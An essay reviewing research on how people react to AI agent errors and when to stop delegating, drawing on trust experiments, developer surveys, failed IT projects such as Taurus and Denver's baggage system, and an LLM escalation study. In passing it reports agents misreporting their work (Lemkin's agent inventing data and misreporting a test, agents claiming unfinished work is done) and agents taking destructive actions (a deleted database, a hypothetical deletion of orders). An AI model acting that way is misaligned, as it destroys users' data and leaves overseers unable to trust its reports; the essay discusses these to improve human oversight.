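| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Success rate that would justify the bid | Bid if the demonstrated success rate carried over |
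|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | 54% | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | 48% | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | 42% | $0.25 |

By this benchmark, bids started too low and fell too little as failures increased. People who saw a tool succeed nine times in ten bid as if it would work about half the time. Four more failures should have cut the bid by $0.20 but cut it by only $0.06. The same people can therefore look too harsh when judged by how much they trust the tool, and too lenient when judged by how much an extra error changes that trust.

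The benchmark assumes that the tool would succeed as often for participants as it did in the demonstration, but they had reason to doubt this. In the demonstration, the tool followed instructions that someone else had supposedly written. In the bidding stage, participants wrote their own instructions and did not see the results until the end of the study. Someone unsure of their ability to instruct the tool should bid less and give less weight to how it performed for somebody else.

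The method used earlier for the shop owner shows how much doubt this would take. Suppose a participant arrived with an expectation equivalent to having seen 9 successes in 23 attempts, or about 39%. They would then estimate the chance of success at 18/33 after watching nine successes in ten, 16/33 after seven, and 14/33 after five. Multiplying these estimates by $0.50 gives $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21, exactly the average bids. A fairly pessimistic but consistent person would therefore have made the same bids. This doesn't prove that participants reasoned this way, but it makes the small drop in bids weak evidence of irrationality.

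Bids are also noisy. Participants could bid up to just under $0.50, so careless ones who picked a number at random would average about $0.25. Their bids would pull all three averages toward $0.25 and hide some of the reaction to errors. But carelessness alone can't explain the lowest average, $0.21 after five failures, because a random bid and the benchmark bid would both be about $0.25 in that case. Participants may have bid less because they disliked the risk or didn't want to bother writing instructions.

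Anthis and colleagues expected failures on simple diagrams to deter people more than failures on complex ones, but the difference was small enough to be chance ($0.23 against $0.25). People who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI were the exception. After five failures on simple diagrams, they bid $0.09 less than people who followed the subject daily or weekly. The finding is exploratory, but it suggests that newcomers may take a silly mistake more seriously than people who have heard that AI makes them.

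Prior expectations could also explain why some regular users barely react to errors. Sal, the medical student who laughed off an invented figure, told Beacock and colleagues, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place." Someone who already expects errors learns little from one more. But expecting errors doesn't by itself limit the harm they do, so a user like Sal still needs to check the output or avoid using the tool for anything important.

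### What people do once they use agents

Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, as described earlier.

The first trend looks like growing complacency and the second like growing vigilance. If Anthropic is right that experienced users watch the agent instead of approving every step, auto-approval is a poor measure of inattention. A user who lets the agent run tests without asking but stops it when it starts rewriting the wrong file may be supervising better than one who clicks "yes" at every step.

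Watching an agent and interrupting it works only if the user has time to step in. This approach suits a long refactoring job that the user can undo, but it would have done little to help PocketOS, whose database was deleted in nine seconds.

Anthropic also gives reasons for caution in interpreting these results. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so new users look careful at first even if they didn't choose to be. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which would need more human input even if these users were no better at supervising it. Nearly all the sessions involved software, which is easier to test than legal or medical work.

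Some of the rise in auto-approval could come from cautious users quitting. Suppose 20 of every 100 new users use auto-approval. If 50 of the other 80 quit and everyone else stays, the rate among those who remain is 40%, even though nobody has changed a setting. It's unlikely that so many would quit from only one group, but if cautious users quit even somewhat more often than the rest, the rise would still overstate how much individual users relax.

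Most importantly, averages grouped by users' experience don't show what anyone did after an error. People also interrupt because the agent is slow, hangs or does too much (17% of interruptions), or because they have changed their minds about what they want (5%). Anthropic could learn more by comparing each user's permission settings in the ten sessions before a serious error with those in the ten sessions after it.

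Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and identifies those that ran into trouble, such as an error, a failed test or a frustrated user. When the user appeared to be a novice at the task, 19% of troubled sessions ended in failure without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for other users.

Novices abandoned more of their troubled sessions partly because fewer of those sessions succeeded. Only 60% ended in at least partial success, compared with about 80% for users of intermediate skill or above. But dividing abandoned sessions by all failed ones suggests that novices also gave up on a larger share of their failures (nearly half, compared with between a quarter and just over a third for more skilled users).

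These figures are limited because Claude rated each user's skill by reading the session, and someone who gives up early leaves little evidence of skill. "Novice" also refers to knowledge of the task, so someone with long experience of agents can be a novice at tax law. And abandoning a session is a very mild form of withdrawal, since the user may soon start another.

### Developers who have heard of incidents

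The survey by Wu and colleagues seems to show people not reacting at all. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%).

The odds of approving without close review were 103 to 44 among developers who knew of a problem and 20 to 26 among the others, so they were about three times as high in the first group. After the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and for how they were recruited, the odds ratio was 2.76. The 95% confidence interval is 1.32 to 5.78, so the association is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

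The survey collected all its answers at one time, so it cannot show whether learning about an incident makes developers careless or whether the carelessness came first. A developer who approves commands without reading them is more likely to have one go wrong, and therefore to know of an incident. Heavy users may also hear about more problems and face more approval requests than they can read. Wu and colleagues adjusted for frequency of use, but not for the number of requests or deadline pressure.

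Developers who knew of an incident had not necessarily experienced one themselves. The question included milder problems, such as code with hardcoded passwords, which they could have read about online. The approval figures are also self-reported, and developers interested in security may be more aware of how often they approve things without checking them properly.

Finally, the survey covered only people who still used agents. It would have missed any developers who quit after learning of an incident, and if those developers were the careful ones, the remaining users would look more careless. This probably can't explain the whole gap. If 43% of the developers who knew of a problem had originally approved without close review, about two-thirds of the rest would have had to quit to raise the figure to 70%.

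The survey also suggests that users learn from more ordinary errors. Among developers who had stepped in because an agent used too much time or money, 63% wanted it to check in when a task took more than expected, compared with 20% of other developers. Those who had intervened because an agent changed more than they asked for were more likely to want it to check in before departing from the plan. Wu and colleagues found no such link for risky commands.

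One possible reason is that an agent may misunderstand a request or waste tokens several times a week, which gives the user many chances to learn where it needs watching. Few people see an agent run a destructive command often enough to learn the same way. But the sample was small, and the absence of a clear link doesn't prove that users fail to learn from dangerous errors.

### When each reaction is likely

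People probably react more strongly to errors they see before adopting an agent than to errors they see after investing in it. Before adoption, the errors may be most of what they know about the agent, and they lose little by declining it. Later, they can weigh a failure against past successes, and they have habits, finished work and perhaps a reputation to protect. They can also respond without giving up the agent, by watching it more closely or restricting what it does.

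Users are partly justified in reacting less to later errors, because they have a longer record by which to judge the agent. But they react too little when they treat a persistent fault as bad luck or have stopped checking the agent's work.

Timing is clearly not the only influence. The people in the smoky hallway had invested nothing in the robot and followed it anyway, and some people who are very attached to an agent react firmly to its errors. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of people who had set up AI agents as companions, describes a participant whose agent changed files on her computer and broke its own messaging connection. "I changed his permissions to read-only," she told the researchers. Another lost patience after her agent repeatedly picked the wrong tool despite her corrections. The study also reports that a participant who felt hurt by her agent's failures discussed design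 changes with it and generally expected to regain her trust in it.

Users seem most likely to overreact to an error when it is obvious, someone asks them to choose on the spot, and the alternative is their own judgement. They seem most likely to underreact when the failure is hard to see, they are in a hurry, or the work continues unless they stop it. Most experiments on algorithm aversion resemble the first situation, but most everyday delegation to agents resembles the second. This is a reason to expect established users to react too little, especially to rare and serious errors. It is still an inference, because the studies differ in machines, tasks and stakes as well as timing.

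### The missing study

Researchers still need to show the same agent's errors to people who have invested in it and people who have not, then observe how much access each group gives it. Mittal and colleagues come closest, because they asked experienced users how different failures would affect their willingness to keep delegating. But their participants responded to written scenarios, and people are poor at predicting what they will do. For example, Lemkin said he would never trust Replit again but soon went back to working with it.

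Varying when the error occurs would not be enough, because people who see it later have also seen more successes and should react less. Dietvorst and colleagues used a method that would solve this problem. In their last study, they showed each participant exactly the predictions that one participant in their first study had seen.

A study of AI agents could have half the participants choose and set up an agent, then delegate paid work to it for two weeks. The agent would make a few staged, harmless errors. Each remaining participant would watch recordings of one user's sessions, including every error, without having chosen the agent or put any work into it. Everyone would then decide whether, for the next batch of tasks, the agent should have full access, ask for approval before each action, or do none of the work.

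The users and the people who watched would have the same evidence, so if the users gave the agent more access, their involvement would explain the difference. The researchers would set the agent's failure rate and the losses it could cause, and could tell both groups the losses. They could then calculate the best level of access given the record both groups had seen. Comparing each group's choice with that level would show whether the users had reacted too little or the others too much, which comparing the groups only with each other could not show.

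Observers who watch recordings may get bored and miss errors that a user would notice. To account for this, the researchers could give half of each group a list of the errors before participants decide how much access to give the agent. If users who read the list still gave more access than observers who read it, ignorance of the errors could not explain the difference.

With about 390 people in each of the two main groups, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 40% in the share who choose full access. Comparing the effects of the list would take more people. The researchers should also keep in touch with anyone who stops using the agent during the two weeks, because usage data and surveys of current users leave these people out.

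## What failed IT projects show about stopping late

Companies and governments were struggling to decide when to abandon troubled software projects decades before anyone could delegate work to an AI agent. Of the older decisions that researchers have studied closely, these decisions most resemble a user's choice to stop delegating. Unfinished software is hard to inspect, so managers often can't tell how much a team has achieved. The work also tends to seem nearly done, because programmers' estimates often climb steadily to about 90% complete and then hardly move. Some teams have reported 90% for half of a project's total duration. The people who know about the trouble can rarely stop the project themselves.

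A user who can't read code depends on an agent's account of its progress in much the same way. But the projects in this research cost millions, took years and involved no agents.

### How often projects carry on too long

In a survey published in 2000, Keil and colleagues wrote to 2,231 American auditors who check companies' computer systems, and 579 replied. They chose auditors because auditors rarely lose their jobs when a project fails. They asked a random 70% of the auditors to describe a troubled project that had kept receiving resources although the auditor thought managers should have stopped or redirected it. The rest were asked to describe a completed project that had gone smoothly.

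The 361 auditors with the most relevant experience reported seeing such escalation in an average of 1.9 of their last five projects, or 38%. Over their whole careers, they estimated the rate at 30%. These figures could be too high if companies send auditors to projects already in trouble, or too low if companies that employ auditors manage projects better than most. Escalation lasted 21 months on average before managers ended the project or changed its direction.

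Only 23% of the escalated projects were completed successfully, compared with 84% of the others. The gap is partly due to selection, since the researchers had asked for comparison projects that went smoothly. The 23% is more informative, because these companies eventually got a working system even though an auditor had wanted managers to stop or change course. Some of these projects may have succeeded only because managers did change course, and others may have cost more than they were worth. Escalated projects that went over budget did so by an average of 156%.

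Keil and colleagues then tested which explanation of escalation best separated the two groups. The auditors answered yes-or-no questions about the main decision-maker, and the researchers built a statistical model for each explanation, including project size in each one. They tried the models on a quarter of the projects, which they had held back.

| Explanation | Typical evidence about the decision-maker | Escalated projects classified correctly | Smooth projects classified correctly |
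|---|---|---|---|
| Self-justification | Would look bad if the project ended | 87% | 43% |
| Sunk cost | Gave past spending as a reason to continue | 83% | 38% |
| Conflict of interest | Hid bad news from superiors | 68% | 60% |
| Nearness to completion | Said the project was too close to the end to stop | 72% | 81% |

The model based on nearness to completion was the best overall at telling escalated projects from smooth ones. The models based on self-justification and sunk cost identified more of the escalated projects, but they mislabelled more than half of the smooth ones.

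This is weaker support than it seems for the laboratory finding that people like to finish what is nearly done. A manager whose project is going well has no reason to argue that it is too late to quit, so the argument may show only that someone had questioned the project. The auditors were also judging other people's motives from memory. Their answers about completion and past spending overlapped so much that the researchers dropped one of the two questions about spending.

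### Taurus, 1986 to 1993

Taurus was the London Stock Exchange's attempt to replace paper share certificates with electronic records. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Cutting Your Losses* tells its history, drawing on a 1996 book by the management scholar Helga Drummond. The Exchange began the project in May 1986, expecting it to take three years and cost £6 million. By autumn 1988 the estimate had risen to £60 million, and in March 1989 the Exchange abandoned that design.

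It started again later in 1989. Banks, brokers and other firms wanted different systems, and since none would compromise, the Exchange combined their 17 designs into one. The new Taurus would cost £50 million and open in October 1991. These are some of the estimates that followed, with the time remaining at each point:

| Date of estimate | Expected launch | Months left |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1989 | October 1991 | 22 |
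| January 1991 | April 1992 | 15 |
| May 1991 | May 1992 | 12 |
| October 1991 | May 1993 | 19 |
| December 1992 | About the end of 1995 | 36 |

After three years of building, the Exchange was further from finishing than when it began. Every month, a securities industry committee asked whether the project had moved forward. One member told Drummond (*Riding a tiger*, 1998) that the technical team always said yes, "but you are no nearer the end, because the end keeps moving."

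Peter Rawlins became the Exchange's chief executive in November 1989. He says that he doubted Taurus from the start, but that everyone told him to leave it alone. In 1990 the project manager, John Watson, said publicly, "The timing on the whole project is fine" (Willcock, 1993, *The City comes unplugged*). That June the Exchange hired an American company, Vista, to adapt its existing software, before anyone had finished designing the system it was supposed to run. The Exchange expected the changes to cost £1 million (Drummond gives the budget as £4 million). By mid-1992 it had paid £14 million and the work was half done.

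The clearest chance to stop came in 1991. By October the Exchange had spent its entire £50 million budget, and lawyers and security specialists had raised problems nobody had planned for. In August the Exchange had asked the accountants Coopers & Lybrand, who were already helping to run Taurus, to review it. They thought it was still feasible, and the board kept paying. Drummond points out that the reviewers considered how much more time and money Taurus needed, when they should have asked what the Exchange was doing and why. The Exchange had also dismissed its external monitors, Touche Ross, to save money.

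In autumn 1992 Watson asked for 18 more consultants. Rawlins refused and asked another firm, Andersen Consulting, to examine the project. In December Andersen reported that the system was "not designed, let alone built" and needed three more years. Rawlins decided to cancel the project. He expected the board to dismiss the decision as a loss of nerve, so he had a senior Coopers partner investigate. The partner largely agreed with Andersen. Rawlins's staff worked out how the Exchange would manage without Taurus, while he privately prepared the chairman, the Bank of England and leading firms for the news.

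On March 11, 1993, the Exchange cancelled Taurus, and Rawlins resigned. The Exchange had spent more than £80 million, at least £30 million of it after the original budget ran out. Other firms had spent an estimated £400 million preparing for the system.

Even then, some staff thought it was too early to cancel. One told The Independent that it was "crazy to scrap it" after they had got so far. The Exchange's chairman said that the board had learned only late in 1992 that parts of the system did not work properly, and he blamed "self-delusion" inside the project rather than an intention to mislead. Yet according to *City in 275m pounds computer fiasco* (Willcock, 1993), many financial institutions had known of fundamental problems for at least 18 months. After the cancellation, the Exchange achieved one of Taurus's main purposes without it, cutting the time for settling a trade from three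 weeks to five days while still using paper.

### Denver's baggage system, 1990 to 1995

Denver planned to open a new airport in October 1993. In August 1990 a consultant warned the city that it probably couldn't build and test a fully automated baggage system by then, according to *Denver International Airport* (Gryszkowiec, 1995), testimony to Congress from the federal government's auditor, the General Accounting Office. The city took the advice and chose a conventional system of small tractors pulling carts. But in June 1991 United Airlines agreed to a 30-year lease and wanted automation for its own concourse. The city then decided to automate the whole airport, using the option the consultant had rated the riskiest of five.

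Unfinished construction delayed the opening of Denver's new airport twice, to December 1993 and then to March 1994. After that, the baggage system was the only obstacle. Early tests went badly, and Mayor Wellington Webb moved the opening to May. The Christian Science Monitor's *Opening of Denver's New Airport Delayed* quoted him as saying, "I will not risk Denver's reputation on an inadequately tested baggage system."

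In April the city invited reporters to watch the system move 7,000 bags. They saw piles of clothes lying beneath the tracks, and Webb postponed the opening indefinitely. GAO's *New Denver Airport* (1994) explains one of the faults. After a jam, the software no longer had an accurate record of which carts were full, so the system loaded more bags onto full carts. The bags fell onto the track and caused another jam.

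Webb at first insisted that the airport would not open until the automated system worked. But Denver was now running two airports and repaying the bonds for the new one, at a loss that GAO put at $18 million to $19 million a month. In July 1994, when the contractor still couldn't say when the automated system would be ready, the city decided to build a conventional one for about $51 million, less than it was losing every three months.

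The airport opened on February 28, 1995. Tugs and carts carried baggage for every concourse, and a partly working automated system also served United's. The cost of baggage handling had risen from $195 million to more than $290 million, according to GAO's *Denver International Airport* (1995). Changes to the airport's design account for most of its $1 billion construction overrun, so the baggage system was not the only cause.

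GAO estimated that the delay after January 1994 would cost the airport and airlines about $360 million. Excluding the extra work on baggage systems, the figure is about $275 million. A conventional system would have cost $51 million at the start, so it would have been worth buying if the chance of such a delay was above roughly 19%. The consultant had said that some delay was more likely than not. The true threshold was slightly higher than 19%, because unfinished construction accounts for the first ten weeks of losses. Gryszkowiec also concluded that planning an alternative from the start would have been cheaper.

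Montealegre and Keil (2000), in *De-Escalating Information Technology Projects*, used the Denver case to divide de-escalation, the reduction or redirection of a failing commitment, into four phases:

1. Decision-makers recognise the problem. In Denver, this took failed tests and pressure from the press and federal agencies.
2. They re-examine what they are doing. The city began by trying to fix the baggage system, then realised that its real problem was getting the airport open.
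3. They look for an alternative and persuade others to accept it. A consultant's support made tugs and carts respectable again.
4. They carry out an exit. Webb had to negotiate with United, which refused to give up automation on its own concourse.

MIT Sloan Management Review applies the same phases to Taurus, but neither Taurus nor Denver follows them closely. Rawlins decided to cancel the project before he looked for an alternative, and Denver had chosen its eventual alternative in 1990, before the trouble began. Some of the phases would also come in the same order in any deliberate withdrawal, since nobody can fix a problem before noticing it. The phases are more useful for showing where a withdrawal can stall. By his own account, Rawlins recognised the problem in 1989 and did nothing decisive about it for three years.

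### What came before a change of course

Keil and Robey (1999), in *Turning Around Troubled Software Projects*, interviewed 42 auditors, each about one troubled project. In most cases, senior managers, internal auditors or external consultants had triggered the change of course. No single factor always turned a project around. After the change, managers tended to tolerate failure less, set limits publicly, evaluate the project more regularly and have different people approve and evaluate it. Some of these differences may have resulted from the decision to change course rather than caused it, and auditors may overrate their profession's influence.

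Both withdrawals followed outside reviews, but earlier reviews had not stopped either project. Denver ignored its consultant's warning, and Taurus continued for 19 months after Coopers first reviewed it. In January 1997 an independent firm reported that California would probably never fix its new child support system, in development since 1992, and officials cancelled it that November. The review that ended Taurus differed from the earlier one because Rawlins had already refused the project more money and was ready to act on the answer.

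Interviews with auditors show that often nobody is ready to act. In Keil's *Blowing the Whistle* (1998), one said that telling an executive to end a favourite project would "probably be career suicide". Another wrote report after report until the company bought them lunch, thanked them and said it no longer needed them. A third, whom senior executives trusted, did persuade the board to cancel a project.

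A new manager has less to defend, which may be why banks stopped extending bad loans after the managers who had approved them left. But Rawlins, who was new in 1989, saw his job as reorganising the Exchange and treated Taurus as somebody else's responsibility. His case suggests that a newcomer also needs to take charge of the project, and may need help. In *Making IT Project De-Escalation Happen* (2008), Mähring, Keil and colleagues studied a failed administration system for Danish universities and concluded that withdrawal depends on how people in several roles work together. These roles include a messenger who brings the bad news, a champion who pushes for the exit and sometimes a scapegoat.

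Failures that outsiders could see made it harder to put off a decision. After reporters watched Denver's system scatter luggage, the city could hardly call the problem a minor delay. The monthly losses probably mattered at least as much, because they showed how much waiting cost. Taurus had no comparable public test, and its costs fell partly on hundreds of firms whose spending did not appear in the Exchange's accounts.

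Both withdrawals also depended on having an alternative, though it didn't have to be as good as the original plan. United feared that tugs might take 50 minutes to reach the farthest gates, while the designers of the automated system had aimed for 20. But slow baggage was much better than an airport that couldn't open. Rawlins could point to the Exchange's existing system, which was old but worked.

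Finally, the people in charge needed a way to stop without disgrace. Denver's officials blamed the contractor and called the tugs and carts a "backup". Rawlins offered to take the blame so that the Exchange's board wouldn't have to. He had planned to leave at the end of 1993 anyway, and The Independent reported that he received more than £500,000 for his last year, including £174,000 in compensation. Critics called it "a payment for failure". If it brought the cancellation forward by even a month or two, it probably saved more than it cost. Mähring and colleagues also describe a laboratory experiment in which people were more willing to step back when a superior took some of the blame, as long as they had not already invested too much.

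### How far the comparison holds for agents

Most tasks delegated to agents are tiny compared with Taurus, which lasted nearly seven years and left the Exchange with nothing it could salvage. Someone using an agent may start five tasks in a morning, and can stop one, keep the files and try again next week. Repeated tasks also give the user a record of successes and failures to judge by, which the Exchange's board never had. Users should need much less evidence than the board did before they pause, because stopping an agent by mistake may lose them an afternoon, while the board would have struggled to rehire 350 people if it had cancelled Taurus by mistake.

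The drawback of small projects is that nobody reviews them. A $600 app is too small to justify hiring a firm like Andersen Consulting to examine it. Small steps can also add up unnoticed. Drummond found that many of the changes firms requested to Taurus were trivial by themselves, but that together they wrecked the design. Similarly, a user who grants an agent access to one more folder, then a database, then a payment account could end up with an arrangement they would have refused on the first day.

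Users of AI agents often have more reason to pause a project than the Exchange or Denver did. While the Exchange was building Taurus, share trading shrank and a recession began, so the finished system would have been worth less each year. Agents, by contrast, may improve within months. Waiting also costs many agent users very little, whereas it would have cost Denver millions of dollars a month.

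Progress reports are a more serious problem with agents. The Taurus team seems to have been sincerely optimistic, and a committee member said it would have taken "a phenomenal effort" to prove the team wrong. An agent often writes its own progress report, and Lemkin's agent covered up faults with invented data. But an agent's user can often open the app and try it. The Exchange couldn't test the core of Taurus because nobody had designed it yet.

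Fear of reporting bad news applies in companies where developers see an agent's errors while executives set targets for using it. The auditors' experience suggests that these developers may stay silent, and that executives may ignore those who speak up. The fear doesn't apply to people who use an agent alone, since they both see the trouble and decide what to do about it.

Failed IT projects differ most from AI agents in the kind of harm they cause. Taurus never handled a real trade, and Webb kept the airport closed until it had a working baggage system, so both projects mainly wasted money and time. An agent may work on live data from its first day, and PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. Research on IT projects can therefore help users decide when to stop paying for something, but it offers little guidance on how quickly they must be able to cut off an agent's access.

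Webb's caution does apply to AI agents. He treated continuing to build the system and letting it handle passengers' bags as separate decisions, and a user can likewise let an agent keep working on a copy after a failure. A user can also repeat Denver's most expensive mistake by looking for an alternative only after the agent fails, and then has to keep paying in the meantime. A user who keeps a backup and knows how to finish the job another way can stop at once.

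The estimates for Taurus suggest a check that requires no technical knowledge. The user writes down how much longer the agent is expected to need and compares the figure with the previous one. If the estimate was two more hours on Monday and is three on Wednesday, after the agent worked all of Tuesday, the project is further from completion, however many features the agent has finished. One increase may only mean that the user has asked for more, but several in a row are a good reason to question the whole approach.

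### The projects that nobody writes about

Drummond chose Taurus, and Montealegre and Keil chose Denver, because they were famous failures. Such cases can show how people carried on and what finally made them stop, but not how often carrying on succeeds. Suppose managers persist with 100 troubled projects, 40 of them recover, and two of the other 60 become national scandals. The 40 that recovered will look like ordinary projects that had a difficult year, and a researcher who studies only the two scandals will find that persistence always failed.

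Projects that managers stopped too early are even harder to find, because nobody knows what they would have become. Drummond suspects they may cause greater losses than fiascos like Taurus. She cites research suggesting that people set a mental budget for an activity and tend to quit when they have used it up, even if the activity still looks promising. Mähring and colleagues warn that managers often can't tell a doomed project from a difficult one until afterwards.

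The survey by Keil and colleagues includes some successes, but the auditors chose which projects to describe and already knew how they had ended. To find out how often persistence succeeds, researchers would have to choose projects when the first serious warning appears and follow every one. That could take a decade with projects the size of Taurus. With agents it might take weeks, because vendors already record millions of short tasks. Researchers could select every task in which an agent made a serious error, including those the user then abandoned, and check whether the users who carried on got what they wanted and how much time and money they spent. Since users probably persist with the more promising tasks, researchers would also need to ask a random half of users to pause and try another approach.

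## Reports and stopping rules that lead to a decision

A warning prevents harm only if it reaches someone who can act on it and does. HealthCare.gov, the American government's health insurance website, opened on October 1, 2013, and worked so badly that it seemed to endanger the whole health reform. Keil, Smith and colleagues recount in *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* (2014) that in late March an outside consulting firm had foreseen many of the problems, and that some senior White House officials heard about its report in April. Yet some lawmakers said Congress had heard as late as September that the project was on track.

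For a company to respond to a problem, somebody has to notice it, feel responsible for reporting it, and speak up. A manager then has to accept that the report matters and change course. If each of these five steps happens 80% of the time, only about a third of problems lead to a change of course (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Making one step completely reliable raises that to just 41%, so a company that only improves its warnings will still miss most of its chances to stop.

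### Employees who keep quiet and managers who don't listen

In 2003 Jeff Smith and Mark Keil proposed a theory of why employees keep quiet about troubled software projects. An employee first decides whether someone should report the problem, then whether it is their responsibility, and finally whether they are willing to do it. *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under* (Smith, Keil and Depledge, 2001) had already tested a similar model in an experiment that varied, among other things, how much damage silence would do. People who felt more responsible for reporting were less reluctant to do so. But in a near-exact replication by other researchers, people who felt more responsible were more reluctant to tell someone in their own chain of command, so a sense of duty may not be enough to make people report.

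*The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* summarises other experiments in which employees were less likely to report a problem if they thought it was their own fault or that there was still time to fix it. Both conditions are probably common with agents. The developer who gave an agent its access may feel to blame for what it did, and because another attempt takes only minutes, there always seems to be time to fix the problem before telling anyone. Americans were more willing to report bad news when they could blame an outside vendor, though this made no such difference to South Koreans. Some developers might therefore report failures more readily if their company blames the agent.

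People who do report often make a project look better than it is. In *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting*, Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007) estimated that managers of high-risk projects bias their status reports 60% of the time, and that the bias is about twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic, which would make roughly 40% of reports too optimistic. The estimate came from a simulation model that drew on a few risk experts and a sample of 56 project managers, not from a count of inaccurate reports.

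Snow and Keil (2002), in *A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports*, separate this bias from honest error, in which a manager misjudges how the project is going. Suppose 30 of 100 projects are in trouble, and their managers recognise the trouble in 24 of them. If everyone reports honestly, 76 projects get a clean report, and six of those (8%) are in trouble. If managers hide a third of the trouble they recognise, 84 projects get a clean report, and 14 of those (17%) are in trouble. A clean report is then much less informative, but still useful, because 30% of all the projects are in trouble.

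Audits can make reports worse. *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) draws on interviews with 95 people, most of them involved in nine IT projects in one American state. A state board rated each project green, yellow or red every month and could cut off its funding. When the research began, the board rated eight of the nine green, but the researchers found misreporting on every project but one. On one of them, managers reported unfinished work as finished and moved the rest into new "phases" that the auditors did not examine. On another, the agency had spent half its vendor budget when the vendors had delivered only a tenth of the functions. The agency reported that the schedule had slipped but did not explain why.

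Keil and colleagues describe a cycle in which project staff felt persecuted by the auditors' questions and volunteered less information. The auditors took the sparse reports as a sign of incompetence or deceit and asked more questions. On the one project without misreporting, the staff and the auditors had met and agreed on what the reports should contain. A single project is weak evidence that such an agreement works, but it is easy to try. A company that checks on its AI agents could similarly tell staff beforehand what counts as a failure and what will happen after they report one.

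Managers may ignore even an honest report, which researchers call the deaf effect. *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (Cuellar, Keil and Johnson, 2006) reports a role-playing experiment in which participants received bad news about a project from an auditor presented as either more or less credible. Participants were more likely to see the news as relevant when the auditor was credible, and those who saw it as relevant were more willing to stop the project. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* appears to describe the same experiment, with 60 students as participants.

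Cuellar (2007), in *A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response*, describes a follow-up in which 105 undergraduates played a project leader who had just heard about serious problems. They chose whether to launch the system or hold it back for more testing. Whether reporting problems was part of the messenger's job affected how relevant they found the news. In a later experiment, described in *The role of a bad news reporter in information technology project escalation*, people again ignored messengers who lacked credibility or an official role. Cuellar (2009), in *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting*, adds that people tend to overrule bad news when they think failure is unlikely or overestimate their control over events.

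These were role-plays with nothing real at stake, but the result is plausible. A junior developer who complains about an agent that a director recommended has no official role in judging agents and perhaps little credibility with the director. Giving one person the job of reporting on the agent would at least solve the first problem.

### When the agent reports on its own work

An agent often writes the first report on its own work, and if the user accepts a report that leaves out a problem, no employee can pass the problem on. Wu and colleagues surveyed developers, and 41% of them said they often encountered agents that claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited what their agents did, and 38% relied on automated tests to review the code. Reading all the code is not a realistic substitute, since 69% agreed that line-by-line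 review could not keep up with the amount agents produce.

An agent has no career to protect, so the reasons employees keep quiet don't explain its false reports, and a more forgiving workplace won't correct them. For the same reason, frequent checks on its work won't make the agent defensive, but they may offend the employee who runs it, particularly if they seem to assess that person.

Users can compare an agent's report with three other kinds of record:

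| Record | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | What the agent attempted, and any problems it mentions | Unfinished work described as finished, and actions it leaves out |
| Independent tests | Whether the work does what the tests check | Faults that nobody wrote a test for, and damage elsewhere |
| Action log | Commands the agent ran, and files it read, changed or deleted | Whether the work is any good |
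| Incident count | Harm that somebody noticed and reported | Harm that nobody noticed, and near misses |

Suppose a user asks an agent to make a slow sales report load faster, and the agent deletes 300 old orders to do it. It then writes that the report loads in two seconds, and a speed test confirms this. The log contains the deletion, but the incident count stays at zero until someone needs one of the deleted orders. A test comparing the number of orders before and after would have caught the problem on the first day if someone had thought to write it.

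Tests are independent only if the agent can't change them and the user gets the results directly. Lemkin's agent misreported the result of a unit test, and he would not have been misled if he had run the test himself. The log should likewise come from the system that carries out the commands, because an agent's summary of its own actions is also a self-report.

Incident counts are the easiest record to misread, because zero incidents can look like proof of safety. If an agent has completed n tasks without an incident, its true incident rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 60 clean tasks, for example, the rate could still be one incident in 20 tasks. A falling count may also mean only that people have stopped reporting, and a company should suspect this if the number of forbidden actions in the log hasn't fallen too.

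### Asking an AI whether to stop

Since people defend their own decisions and shade their reports, an AI with no stake in the outcome might seem a better judge of when to stop. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave versions of Staw's investment task, in which students had divided money between two company divisions, to a language model. They used o4-mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025, and ran 6,500 trials. These are the results when the division in question had done badly:

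| The model's role | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decided alone, after choosing the division itself | 500 | Gave it an average of $4.65 million of $20 million |
| Decided alone, after someone else chose | 500 | Gave it an average of $5.18 million of $20 million |
| Advised an executive who wanted to reinvest | 500 | Never supported the plan |
| Deliberated in a pair, with one model in charge | 249 | Escalated in 46.2% of trials |
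| Deliberated in a pair of equals | 251 | Escalated in 99.2% of trials |
| Played an executive with a personal stake | 2,000 | Gave it an average of 69% of $50 million |

When the model decided alone, it did better than Staw's students, who gave more than $13 million to a failing division they had picked themselves. The model gave slightly less to its own failed choices than to other people's, and it never gave a failed choice more than $8 million.

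The model's results as an adviser are less reassuring. When the executive proposed moving the money to the other division, the model supported the plan in 85.8% of trials if the original division was recovering, but in only 12.6% if it was declining. Good advice would have been closer to the reverse. In places, Barkett and colleagues label these figures as support for escalation, so it isn't certain what the model was endorsing. On either reading, the model's rejection of a bad plan doesn't mean it will recommend a good one.

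The published numbers behind the striking result for pairs of equals are inconsistent. The paper reports that the average share of money going to the consumer division was 46.2% for pairs with a leader and 99.2% for equals, which are identical to the two escalation rates. It also gives the overall average as 48.7%, but groups of these sizes would give 72.8%. At least one figure must be wrong, and someone should repeat the experiment before anybody relies on the result.

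In the trials with a personal stake, the prompt described a finance executive who had championed the failing division for more than two decades, held stock options tied to it, was going through a divorce and had a child's college fees to pay. Such an executive might gain personally from propping up the division, so the model may simply have been playing a self-interested character well. Barkett and colleagues tested only one model, now more than a year and a half old, so their percentages may not apply to current models.

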